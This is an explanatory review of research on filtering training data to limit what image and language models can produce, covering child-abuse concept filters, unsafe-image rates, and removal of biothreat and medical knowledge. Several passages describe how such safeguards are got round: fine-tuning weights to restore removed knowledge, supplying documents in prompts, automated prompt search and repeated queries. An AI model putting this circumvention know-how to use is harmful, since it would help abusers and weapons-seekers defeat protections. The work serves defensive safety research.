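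Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, separated different kinds of bilingual text. They trained 12 models from scratch, each with 1.35 billion parameters, for the same number of steps. Removing every document they identified as bilingual, about 2% of the data, cut the average translation score from 22.3 to 9.8 BLEU. Scores on multilingual reasoning and understanding tasks changed by at most 4%.

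They then put back one kind of document at a time. Texts with matching translations, such as a rental listing in both French and English, made up 14% of the bilingual documents but brought the score back to 20.2. Documents that mixed languages without translating, such as forum discussions, made up 72% but raised it only to 12.4. A filter that removed most of the bilingual documents but missed the translated listings would have lowered the score very little. The 9.8 points that remained without bilingual documents may come from related material, or from a few translations that slipped past the filter.

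Counts can also mislead because some captions don't match their images and because images vary in quality. Udandarao and colleagues found that in 5% to 36% of image-caption pairs, depending on the collection, the image and caption had no concept in common. Verma and colleagues found that only about 60% of images whose captions named an artist or person actually showed that artist's work or that person. Both studies corrected their counts for these mismatches. But the estimate of 200 to 600 images assumes that every remaining image is equally useful and that no hidden factor affects both frequency and imitation.

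Duplication matters because a count doesn't distinguish a thousand copies of one page from a thousand different pages. In the biography experiments, when biographies made up a small share of the training data, Gu and colleagues got models to memorise more of them in total by including fewer and repeating each one more often. A model can therefore learn very different amounts about a subject from two collections with the same amount of text on it.

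Udandarao and colleagues ruled out the possibility that models do well on common concepts only because the training data contains pictures that closely resemble the test pictures. They removed the 50 million most similar images from a collection of 200 million, and the log-linear trend remained, although performance fell overall. The trend also appeared in models trained entirely on synthetic images, which had a different mix of concepts. Neither check separates the effect of a concept's frequency from the effect of the amount of related material.

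It also matters what researchers count. Merullo and colleagues found that the quality of a fact's internal representation correlated more strongly with how often its two halves appeared together (0.82) than with how often either half appeared alone (0.66 and 0.59). For images, *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) found that CLIP could match captions to pictures of objects it had never seen together. The frequency of each separate object predicted how well it did this, even though a count of the combination would have been zero. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (Qu and Xie, 2025) reports that performance is still better for pairs that appear together more often than chance, including in larger models built on CLIP.

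### From harmless tasks to misuse

None of these studies tested a harmful ability. Applying their results to misuse assumes, among other things, that the harmful task resembles the tasks they measured, most of which involve recognising an object or recalling a fact. Smith and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether their curve holds for procedural knowledge (how to do something). Gu and colleagues saw the same sudden thresholds when models learned to calculate the slope of a line, which is some evidence that skills can follow the same pattern as facts.

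Another assumption is that a drop in the average score reflects the drop in danger. Some harmful tasks need several steps to go right. If a task has five independent steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time, it completes the whole task about 17% of the time. If filtering lowers the success rate per step to 58%, a 12-point loss as in the worked example, the completion rate falls to about 7%. Partial removal could therefore matter more for long tasks than the log-linear relation suggests, unless the user can spot and correct the model's mistakes.

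The amount of related material will also differ between subjects, and perhaps between families of viruses. Filtering the training data may not prevent a model from learning a dangerous procedure that is mostly ordinary chemistry, even if it would work for a more unusual procedure.

These studies mostly measure what a model can recall without help. *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) describes a system that finds a relevant document in the training data and gives it to the model along with the question. This substantially improved answers to questions with few related training documents. Even if a filter keeps a rare fact out of a model's weights, a user who has a document containing it can still give that document to the model.

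## Image models that combine permitted concepts into a prohibited one

Child sexual abuse material combines children and sexual content, each of which appears in lawful images. An image model that has learned about both may be able to combine them, even if its training data contained no illegal pictures. Child-safety organisations therefore advise developers to keep the two apart in training data. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested a filter that removes pictures of children and found that it made such pictures only slightly harder to get from a model.

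### How a model draws something it has never seen

*Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) gives the example of a cow jumping over a candlestick, which a model could draw through compositional generalisation. Only two captions in the study's training data mentioned both a cow and a candlestick, and neither described that scene. A model may still be able to draw it if its training data showed cows in many settings and candlesticks in many others.

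Whether a model can combine concepts in this way depends on what varies in its training data. Suppose a training set has lizards in many colours, and other objects in the same colours. Learning colour and shape separately reduces the loss on more pictures at once than memorising any one pairing does. It also lets the model draw a lizard in a colour that no lizard had in training. But if every panda in the training set is black and white, nothing in the data separates a panda's colour from its shape.

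In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) found that Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew lizards and goldfish in new colours, but when they asked for a panda in a new colour, it changed the background or the lighting instead.

Okawa and colleagues trained small models on drawings showing four of the eight possible combinations of shape (circle or triangle), colour (red or blue) and size (large or small). The models learned those four combinations first, then the ones that differed from a training example in only one property. They learned the small blue triangle, which differed from every training example in at least two properties, last and quite suddenly.

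The suddenness has a simple explanation. A drawing is correct only if all three properties are right, so the chance of success is roughly

$$p = p_{\text{shape}} \times p_{\text{colour}} \times p_{\text{size}}.$$

If each of the three properties is right 60% of the time, the whole drawing is right 22% of the time. If each is right 90% of the time, the whole drawing is right 73% of the time. In the experiment, colour held the models back, because they kept drawing in red, the more common colour, until late in training. Someone who tested them halfway through might have concluded that they couldn't make the combination.

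Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, tested which training data makes models better at combining concepts in new ways. They trained models from scratch on simple coloured shapes, keeping the total number of images fixed while varying how many combinations the images covered. Covering more combinations improved results on unseen ones, but adding more images of the same combinations gave no consistent gain. The models got about 40% of the unseen combinations right when each shape appeared in two colours on average, and all of them right with six or more colours per shape.

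Some pairs of properties were much harder. Models that had to draw a given number of a given shape got the shape right in only 10% of unseen cases, even after training on three quarters of the combinations. In most of their drawings, the objects touched and merged. The models also had trouble drawing sizes beyond their training range. After training on circles with a radius of 5 to 20 pixels, they could draw circles of 24 pixels but failed at 27 and above.

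Photographs on the web show children in many different places, clothes and poses. If the finding about variety applies to photographs, a model should easily combine "child" with other concepts, and removing some of the pictures would have little effect unless it also removed most of the variety. Sethi and colleagues leave open how far their results apply to natural images.

### Keeping two kinds of lawful images apart

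A training set with every illegal picture removed may still contain adult pornography and many ordinary pictures of children. *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), published by the child-safety organisation Thorn with All Tech Is Human, warns that some models can combine the two. It asks developers of open-source models to make "best efforts" to keep images, video and audio of children out of any dataset that contains adult sexual content. For tools that make people look younger, it recommends using no adult sexual content. It also acknowledges that cleaning the data too thoroughly could weaken a model's other abilities.

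According to Thorn, eleven companies have publicly committed to the guide's principles: Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Invoke, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. OpenAI's (2024) announcement, dated 23 April, names all except Invoke.

The principles give companies much freedom. They call for developers to "address the risk" of having both kinds of material in a dataset, which a company might try to do without separating them. Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* lists separation among its specific commitments. Meta (2024) committed to the principles "to be applied as appropriate".

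A year and a half later, Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) reported that leading companies had filtered abuse material out of multiple datasets. It said this "isn't enough" because models can still combine lawful images of children with adult sexual content, and that more companies needed measures to stop models from combining the two. Thorn relied partly on what the companies told it and did not verify their figures.

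### What earlier filters achieved

Creţu and colleagues describe two earlier attempts to make image models safer by filtering their training data. In one, Nichol and colleagues trained a model without pictures of people and could not get it to produce any images of people, harmful or harmless. Filtering out people would also prevent abuse images, but a model that can't draw people is much less useful than today's commercial ones.

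The makers of Stable Diffusion 2 filtered less drastically, removing images that an automatic classifier scored as probably explicit. Other researchers later showed that the model could still produce sexually explicit images. The classifier may have missed some explicit images, or the model may have combined what it learned from milder ones.

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, ran a controlled comparison that helps to distinguish these explanations. They trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter image model on datasets with different shares of unsafe images (including nudity, sexual content, violence and weapons). They then gave each model 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them meant to elicit unsafe images.

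| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe share of generated images |
|---|---|
| 9.6% | 26.4% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| None | 16.6% |

Removing every image that the classifier flagged still left 16.6% of the outputs unsafe. To check whether missed images were responsible, Friedrich and colleagues made a stricter dataset by removing any image that at least one of four classifiers flagged. The figure fell only to 13.6%. They think much of the remaining unsafe output came from the model's ability to compose unsafe pictures out of safe ones.

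Composition may not explain all of the unsafe images. The text encoder, which turns a prompt into numbers, came from an existing language model. Replacing it with one that other researchers had trained to be safer reduced the share of unsafe images from 16.6% to 9.6%. "Unsafe" was also a broad label that included weapons, and a model may need to combine very little to draw one. The results depended most strongly on the training data for sexual content and nudity, which suggests that removing explicit images weakens a model's ability to produce them, even if it doesn't eliminate it.

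### Finding every picture of a child

Creţu and colleagues chose to filter out images of children instead of sexual content because "child" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct". They counted any depiction of a person under 18, including drawings, statues and pictures that show only part of the body.

Researchers tested more than 20 automated ways of detecting children. Some estimated ages from faces, some searched captions for words like "toddler", and others used an AI model to check whether a picture or caption involved a child. The researchers scored the methods on two sets of images that people had labelled by hand. One was a sample of 10,000 pictures of people from CC3M, a collection of captioned web images. The other had 2,000 pictures from LAION-Face, a larger collection in which every image contains a face.

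The best method caught 93.9% of the pictures of children in the CC3M sample. It asked a vision model about each picture and its caption, and also searched the caption for a long list of words. But it wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures without children, and almost two thirds of the pictures it flagged had no child. Methods that used only captions caught at most 59% of the pictures of children.

The most effective method for LAION-Face caught 92.4% of the children, but Creţu and colleagues estimated that running it on the whole collection would take 11,920 days and cost more than $23,000. They instead used the CC3M method on both collections, although it caught only 87.3% of the children in LAION-Face. Even that method took nine days on eight high-end AI chips.

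A detection rate of 94% sounds high, but it leaves many pictures in a large dataset. Suppose that a developer has a billion images and that 7% of them show children, as in CC3M:

- The dataset contains 70 million pictures of children.
- The filter catches 94% of them, or 65.8 million.
- It misses the other 4.2 million.

If the filter also discarded 27.2% of all images, as it did in CC3M, the developer would lose 272 million images, about 206 million of which would show no child.

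Okawa and colleagues suggested that a filter may not have to be perfect, as long as it leaves too few examples for the model to learn the concept. But in their experiments, the model needed only about ten examples to learn one of the concepts. Verma and colleagues estimated that a model needs 200 to 600 images to learn a particular artist or face. That estimate may not apply to a broad concept like "child", but if it did, a filter would have to catch 99.999% of the 70 million pictures to leave only 600.

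However, the share of missed pictures in a dataset may be a better measure of the risk than their absolute number. Friedrich and colleagues put the same 96,000 unsafe images into a dataset of one million and a dataset of eight million, and trained a model on each for the same number of steps. The model trained on the smaller dataset produced unsafe pictures 26.2% of the time, and the other 20.6%. So with a fixed amount of training, a filter that misses 6% may not become less effective as the dataset grows. Creţu and colleagues expect larger datasets to make filtering less effective, because more pictures of children remain and the models generalise better. This prediction could still be right in practice, because commercial developers tend to train for longer on larger datasets.

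### Counting attempts

Someone who wants a prohibited picture doesn't need the model to produce it every time. Creţu and colleagues therefore measured how many attempts, or queries, a person would need. Let $r$ be the probability that one query succeeds. If the queries are independent, the probability that all $n$ of them fail is $(1-r)^n$. Their measure is the smallest $n$ for which

$$1-(1-r)^n \ge \alpha,$$

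where $\alpha$ is the chance of at least one success. They set $\alpha$ to 0.95. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(1-\alpha)}{\ln(1-r)} \right\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

For example, suppose 23% of queries succeed. The chance that 11 queries all fail is $0.77^{11}$, or 5.6%, so the chance of at least one success is 94.4%. A twelfth query raises it to 95.7%, so $n$ is 12.

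| Success rate per query | Queries needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 23% | 12 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

When the success rate $r$ is low, the number of queries $n$ needed for a 95% chance of at least one success is about $3/r$. If a filter cuts the success rate from 50% to 23%, a determined person needs only seven more queries to have the same chance, even though the filter may look effective in a chart of average results.

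Creţu and colleagues propose that a developer decide how long a successful search should take, and give 20 years as an example. At five seconds per query, 20 years allows about 126 million queries. The success rate would then have to be below about one in 42 million, which is too low for any ordinary test to measure directly.

### What the filter changed

Researchers can't lawfully test models on abuse material, so Creţu and colleagues used a proxy task, generating a child wearing glasses. They still filtered the concept "child", and glasses stood in for sexual content. They chose glasses because, like nudity, glasses can change how recognisable a person is and whether they look like a child.

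The researchers trained the image-generating part of Stable Diffusion 1 from scratch on 2.3 million images from CC3M and, separately, on 34.3 million from LAION-Face. For each collection, they trained one model on all the images and another on the filtered set. The two models had the same starting weights, settings and data order, so only the filtering differed. People recruited online rated how confident they were that each generated picture showed a child wearing glasses. A picture counted as a success if the rater was at least slightly confident.

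The raters were clearly less confident about pictures from the filtered models, but getting a picture of a child wearing glasses took only 12 queries with the filtered CC3M model and 9 with the filtered LAION-Face model. An automated search for better prompts reduced these to 9 and 7. Creţu and colleagues describe this as only a few more queries than with the unfiltered models.

They attribute the lower numbers for LAION-Face to its larger size. But the filter also missed about 13% of the children in that dataset, compared with 6% in CC3M, and every picture in LAION-Face includes a face. Any of these differences could have made it easier to generate a child.

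The filter had a larger effect on how old the children looked. In successful pictures, they looked about seven and a half years old on average with the unfiltered models and about 15 with the filtered ones. The query count of 12 does not reflect this change, because pictures of either age count as successes. Both ages also fall under the legal definition of a child, so the filter did not prevent the prohibited category, but it did make pictures of young children harder to get.

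Part of the problem was that the filter missed so many pictures. To simulate a perfect filter, Creţu and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 1.4 for a Pokémon that first appeared after the model's training. They tried its name and 20 descriptions of it, five times each, and never got a recognisable picture. Complete removal may therefore stop people from getting a concept through prompts alone. But a single cartoon character is probably much easier to exclude than children, because a model can also learn children's features from pictures of adults and dolls. Creţu and colleagues conclude that even perfect filtering gives no protection for open-weight models, because anyone with the weights can train the missing concept back in.

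### Playgrounds and mothers

Filtering out pictures of children also removes whatever else is in those pictures. Creţu and colleagues ran each of the one-word prompts "playground", "mother" and "woman" 50 times on every model and asked people to rate the results.

The filtered LAION-Face model had more trouble drawing playgrounds, but the filtered CC3M model did not. Creţu and colleagues suspect that the filter removed most of the playgrounds from LAION-Face, because every picture in that dataset contains a face and the faces in playground pictures mostly belong to children. CC3M has many pictures without people, so it probably kept enough playgrounds for the model to learn from.

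The filtered models could still draw mothers, in some cases more reliably, perhaps because the remaining pictures of mothers were simpler. But the mothers looked older, and the filtered LAION-Face model more often drew women and mothers as paintings or other artwork, which suggests that it had more difficulty with realistic photographs of them.

Creţu and colleagues also tried less aggressive filters, which wrongly flagged far fewer pictures but missed slightly more children. On LAION-Face, the mothers no longer looked significantly older. On CC3M, however, the new filter made playgrounds harder to generate, which the original filter had not done.

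A standard measure of image quality, which compares large sets of generated and real pictures, detected almost none of this. In most cases it showed no significant change after filtering. Friedrich and colleagues used similar overall measures and also found no measurable loss of quality from their filter, but it may have had side effects on particular subjects that such measures would not reveal.

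### Is a child wearing glasses too easy?

One objection to these results is that glasses are unusually easy to add to a picture of a child. Glasses appear on people of all ages in many settings, and Sethi and colleagues found that this kind of variety helps models combine concepts. The filter must also have missed some pictures of children wearing glasses, so the models may not have had to combine anything new. By contrast, a dataset without illegal images has no examples of the prohibited combination, and its sexual content shows only adults.

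*When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for the objection. The researchers trained models on computer-generated scenes, and the more of the possible combinations they left out, the worse the models did on unseen ones. The models found new pairings of colours and objects easiest, and new pairings of a colour with a spatial arrangement hardest. In more realistic scenes, when asked for two kinds of object that had never appeared together in training, the models often drew only one or got the second one wrong. Adding glasses to a face is probably closer to changing a colour than to arranging several bodies in a scene.

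If the prohibited pair is harder to generate, the same filter would delay an abuser for longer. If filtering halves the success rate, the number of queries rises from 5 to 11 for an easy task (where the rate falls from 50% to 25%) and from 299 to 598 for a hard one (from 1% to 0.5%). The proportional effect on the success rate is the same, but the filter adds 6 queries to the easy task and 299 to the hard one. The figure of 12 queries therefore shouldn't be taken as an estimate for abuse material.

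However, commercial models are larger and train on far more images than the models in this experiment, so they may be better at combining concepts. An abuser may also be willing to make several hundred attempts, since each takes only seconds. Creţu and colleagues note that abusers are highly motivated and could use several accounts. A company that runs its model as an online service can add other barriers, such as blocking suspicious prompts, but Creţu and colleagues did not test filtering together with these.

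The objection applies mainly to the second half of the task, adding something to the picture of a child. It is weaker against the finding that the filtered models could still draw children, because that finding depends on how many pictures the filter missed and what the models learned from them. The finding would probably be much the same with a different proxy.

A better test of composition would use two harmless concepts that never appear together in the training data and are about as hard to combine as the prohibited pair. Nobody can lawfully measure how hard the prohibited pair is to combine, so researchers would have to guess which harmless pair matches it. Creţu and colleagues add that a more complex proxy for the prohibited pair might require larger training datasets, because the comparison only works if the unfiltered model can do the task.

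## Removing dangerous knowledge from language-model training text

Developers can stop a language model from learning much of a dangerous subject by removing text about it before training. In the most thorough public experiment, filtered models scored much closer to chance than an unfiltered one on questions related to biological weapons, and did about as well on general tests. But most of the evidence comes from harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. The filters also removed a lot of useful text.

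### How a filter works

Filtering usually involves seven steps:

1. Developers define the forget domain, for example by listing topics that count as dangerous and neighbouring topics that don't.
2. They collect sample documents and label each one as inside or outside the domain. Experts can supply the labels, but a large language model is much cheaper.
3. They train a classifier on the labelled samples. This is a small model that gives any new document a score between 0 and 1.
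4. They choose a threshold, the score above which a document counts as dangerous.
5. They run the classifier over the training data and remove every document above the threshold.
6. They train a model on the rest. For a controlled comparison, they also train one on the unfiltered data, and top up the filtered data so that both models train on the same amount of text.
7. They test both models on the forget domain and the retain domain.

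The classifier has to be cheap to run because a training set can contain hundreds of millions of documents. Developers can save money by first searching for suspicious words and running the classifier only on documents that contain them.

### Precision and recall

Every classifier makes mistakes, so developers have to decide which kind matters more. Recall is the share of dangerous documents that the filter catches. Precision is the share of flagged documents that really are dangerous:

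$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{dangerous documents flagged}}{\text{all dangerous documents}}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{dangerous documents flagged}}{\text{all documents flagged}}.$$

Suppose a collection has 10,000 documents, 200 of them dangerous. One classifier might give these (invented) results at three thresholds:

| Threshold | Flagged | Dangerous and flagged | Dangerous but missed | Harmless but removed | Precision | Recall |
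|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 130 | 120 | 80 | 10 | 92% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 240 | 170 | 30 | 70 | 71% | 85% |
| 0.1 | 900 | 196 | 4 | 704 | 22% | 98% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.1 reduces missed documents from 80 to 4 but increases discarded harmless documents from 10 to 704. If the log-linear relation held here, with the model's score on the dangerous subject rising 12 points for each tenfold increase in examples, the three filters would lower that score by about 5, 10 and 20 points.

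Researchers often combine the two measures into one number,

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

which is high only if both are high. From top to bottom, the thresholds in the table have F1 scores of 0.73, 0.77 and 0.36. The middle one scores best, but a developer who worries more about leaks than about lost text should choose the lowest. Simple accuracy would be a poor guide, because a filter that flagged nothing would still classify 98% of these documents correctly.

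Precision also depends on how common dangerous documents are. If only 20 of the 10,000 were dangerous, the middle filter would catch about 17 of them and still flag about 71 harmless ones, so its precision would fall from 71% to 19%. A filter that is precise on a test set full of dangerous documents may therefore flag mostly harmless ones in real training data.

### Filtering out knowledge of biological threats

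O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on differently filtered versions of the same data. The filters targeted the kind of knowledge tested by WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote as a fairly harmless proxy for knowledge of biological weapons.

The first stage of the filter checked each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms and sent those containing at least two of the terms to the second stage. A language model had compiled the list by extracting candidate terms from 15,231 scientific papers on the subject and checking each term for relevance. On a labelled test set, the list had 98% recall but only 44% precision.

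The second stage was a classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. O'Brien and colleagues set its threshold very low, at 0.0105, because they preferred removing too much to missing something. The two stages together removed 5% of the documents for the final part of training, compared with the 2% they would have removed at a threshold of 0.5.

The word list flagged about 8% of the 410 million documents in the main part of the training data, so the classifier could skip the rest. Building and running both stages took 0.83% as much computing as training the model. The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 high-end AI chips.

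Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text that included many scientific papers. O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering with the word list alone, which removes everything it flags, and with the word list followed by the classifier.

| Filter in the main part | Filter in the final part | Threat questions, options shown | Threat questions, options hidden | Average of four general tests |
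|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| List | List | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| List | List and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| List and classifier | List | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

Random guessing would score 25% on the threat questions. When the options were hidden from the models, O'Brien and colleagues checked which of the four answers each model assigned the highest probability, and all the filtered models scored at or near chance. When the options were shown, filtering removed between 35% and 50% of the unfiltered model's lead over chance. Some of the remaining lead may come from clues in the options, although the researchers had already dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

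The filtered models could also have scored lower because their training text contained fewer multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues therefore trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on almost 99,000 extra practice items. Both scores rose by about two points and the gap stayed the same, which suggests that it came from missing knowledge rather than a lack of practice.

The general tests cover school and university subjects, everyday physical reasoning, reading and common sense. The results suggest that filtering did little harm to these abilities. A filtered model had the highest average in the table, 57.9%, but this is not good evidence that filtering improves a model, because nearly all of the gain came from one reading test.

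O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false information about biological threats, hoping this would work even better than leaving them ignorant. They had a language model rewrite the scientific papers to include errors, then added the rewritten papers to the training data. This gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the models' scores on the threat questions. They suspect that the false papers still made the models more familiar with the subject's vocabulary, which helped them guess.

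### Putting the knowledge back

To simulate an attacker who has the weights, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the 24,453 papers they had used to build the filter. The fine-tuning ran for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, and took about 17 hours on two high-end chips.

The researchers estimate that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best safeguards that developers add after pretraining, which usually fail within a few hundred steps. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous text. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The same fine-tuning did not affect what the filtered models knew about threats.

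O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. They think good training material may be harder to obtain than computing power, and note that creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. That sum also paid for the test questions and for material on other subjects, so the biology papers alone would cost less.

An attacker can also skip the fine-tuning and put the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract, so filtering had removed facts but not the ability to read and use them.

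Circuit breaking made the models worse at using passages that contained dangerous knowledge, and combining it with filtering of the training text worked better against most attacks than either did alone. But no combination of defences stopped attacks that both fine-tuned a model and gave it such a passage.

How much this weakness matters depends on the attacker. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can already find the right document may not need much help from a model. A novice who can find the document but not understand it might still benefit. A company that runs a filtered model on its own servers could also make use of the weakness by connecting the model to a database of sensitive papers for trusted users only.

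### Anthropic's filter

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested a filter to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared six kinds of classifier on harmful and harmless documents written by a language model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a set of written rules, did best, with an F1 score of 0.96. Running it on all the training data would have cost too much, so they used a much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples, which scored 0.94.

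They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, with the same number of examples. At the threshold they chose, filtering reduced accuracy on the WMDP weapons questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, the model lost a third of its lead over chance:

$$\frac{33.7-30.8}{33.7-25} = \frac{2.9}{8.7} \approx 33\%.$$

Each score has a margin of error of 0.4 points, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere between a quarter and two fifths. The unfiltered model also had little of this knowledge, which left little for the filter to remove. Even so, the result is close to the low end of the range O'Brien and colleagues found when they gave their models the answer options. Chen and colleagues found no significant loss on the harmless tests at this threshold. They didn't test whether fine-tuning could restore the knowledge.

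One of Chen and colleagues' filters used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the classifier with the best F1 score, as a second check on the smaller classifier. This filter failed, and models trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suggest that real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents they had used to test the classifiers. A classifier's F1 score is therefore not enough to show that a filter works, and developers also need to train a model on the filtered data and test it.

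Companies rarely publish details of how they filter pretraining data. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that it filtered the pretraining data of its open-weight model for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that AI companies have the resources for this kind of research but are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining because of competition and worries about copyright.

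### Filtering tokens instead of documents

In their medical experiment, Rathi and Radford compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical tokens inside them. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages.

Labelling single tokens is harder than labelling documents. Rathi and Radford used a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to one recognisable subject. They identified 600 medical features. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these, or if it activated one and was next to another medical token. They then trained a classifier with 224 million parameters on these labels. The classifier used the text on both sides of each token, because a word like "virus" can refer to an infection or to a computer program.

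They tried two ways of filtering tokens. The first, loss masking, leaves the medical tokens in the text but drops them from the prediction loss, so the model processes them without learning to produce them. The second replaces the medical tokens with a placeholder, so the model never receives them.

The labels also show that medical and other text are thoroughly mixed. The document classifier flagged 18% of the documents as medical, but only about half the tokens in those documents were medical. Of all the documents, 77% contained at least one medical token.

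To compare the two methods fairly, Rathi and Radford trained 521-million-parameter models on data with 3% to 50% of the tokens filtered out. When both methods reduced medical ability by the same amount, token filtering reduced biology ability less than the other method did.

With either kind of filtering, the largest models scored near chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. But token filtering had a larger effect than document filtering on the US questions and on a third medical test. The models' answers to health questions differed in the same way. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly named contaminated food. The document-filtered model also mentioned food poisoning but named the wrong bacteria. A model trained with loss masking answered that bullying, peer pressure and social media can contribute to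 botulism.

Rathi and Radford found that filtering was about ten times less effective when it started 40% of the way through training than when it started at the beginning. Mistakes in the labels also weakened the filter considerably. Lowering the threshold for removing text could partly make up for a poor classifier, but it made the model somewhat worse at everything else it learned.

### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

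Rathi and Radford's most striking figures are for effective compute slowdown, which expresses the damage to an ability as wasted training. Suppose that training a filtered model takes an amount of computing $C_f$, and that the model reaches a certain loss on medical text. An unfiltered model would reach the same loss with a smaller amount, $C_b$. The slowdown is

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C_f}{C_b}.$$

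Among the largest models, those trained with tokens replaced predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computing. For those trained with documents removed, the fraction was about one-thirtieth.

These numbers grow much faster than the underlying differences in loss. Loss usually falls slowly as computing increases, roughly as $L = kC^{-\alpha}$, where $k$ and $\alpha$ are constants. It follows that

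$$\text{slowdown} = \left(\frac{L_f}{L_b}\right)^{1/\alpha},$$

where $L_f$ is the filtered model's loss and $L_b$ is the loss of an unfiltered model trained with the same computing. If $\alpha$ were 0.1 (an invented value), a loss 1.4 times as high would mean a slowdown of about 30, and a loss 2.4 times as high would mean a slowdown of about 7,000. Token filtering clearly did more damage than document filtering, but the model was not 230 times worse at medicine in any everyday sense.

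The higher figure is also less certain. Rathi and Radford increased the amount of training text in proportion to model size, so training compute grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. One thirtieth of the largest model's compute would train a model with about 330 million parameters, which is well within the range they tested. One seven-thousandth would train a model with about 22 million, which is smaller than any they tested, so the higher figure seems to depend on extending the curve beyond the data.

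The 7,000-fold figure does not measure how much computing an attacker would need to restore the knowledge. Rathi and Radford tested that separately by fine-tuning the filtered models on medical text until they matched the unfiltered one. They compared the results with a model that had learned medicine and then undergone unlearning, a treatment meant to erase knowledge after pretraining. At the largest size, matching the unfiltered model took 13 times as many tokens after token replacement as after unlearning, 3 times as many after loss masking, and only 1.5 times as many after document filtering.

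That last result is much weaker than the tenfold advantage that O'Brien and colleagues report, although both experiments removed whole documents. They used different models, subjects, safeguards and measures of success, so it is hard to tell which difference matters. Other document filters may not be ten times as durable as the alternatives.

### One model with removable modules

A vaccine researcher may need the same virology knowledge that a developer wants to keep from the general public. With filtering, the developer would have to train a separate model for each group of users. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get several versions of a model from one training run.

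Their method adds small modules to the layers of an ordinary model, one for each restricted subject. The output of this part of a layer is

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

where $h_{\text{in}}$ is the input, $E_1$ is a large core that is always on, and the other $E_i$ are the modules. Each $m_i$ is 1 if that part is on and 0 if it is off.

During training, ordinary text always updates the core. Virology text passes through both the core and the virology module. It always updates the module but only sometimes updates the core, so most of the specialised knowledge should end up in the module. The developer can then switch the module on for trusted users and off for everyone else.

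Updating the core on restricted text more often gives it more of the general knowledge in that text, but also teaches it more of the restricted subject, so the subjects separate less cleanly. In their main experiment, Roland and colleagues let restricted text update the core half the time.

They measured the results with a compute ratio, the fraction of an unfiltered model's training after which it had reached the same loss. A ratio of 1 means no damage, and a ratio of 0.5 corresponds to a slowdown of 2. Their first test used two million simple children's stories, with four topics, such as alien encounters, as the restricted subjects:

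| Method | General stories | Permitted topic | Restricted topics | Restricted topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removable modules | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Unlearning after pretraining | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The modules performed almost identically to filtering, both before and after a short attempt to restore knowledge of the restricted topics. Unlearning left more of that knowledge intact, and fine-tuning restored nearly all of it.

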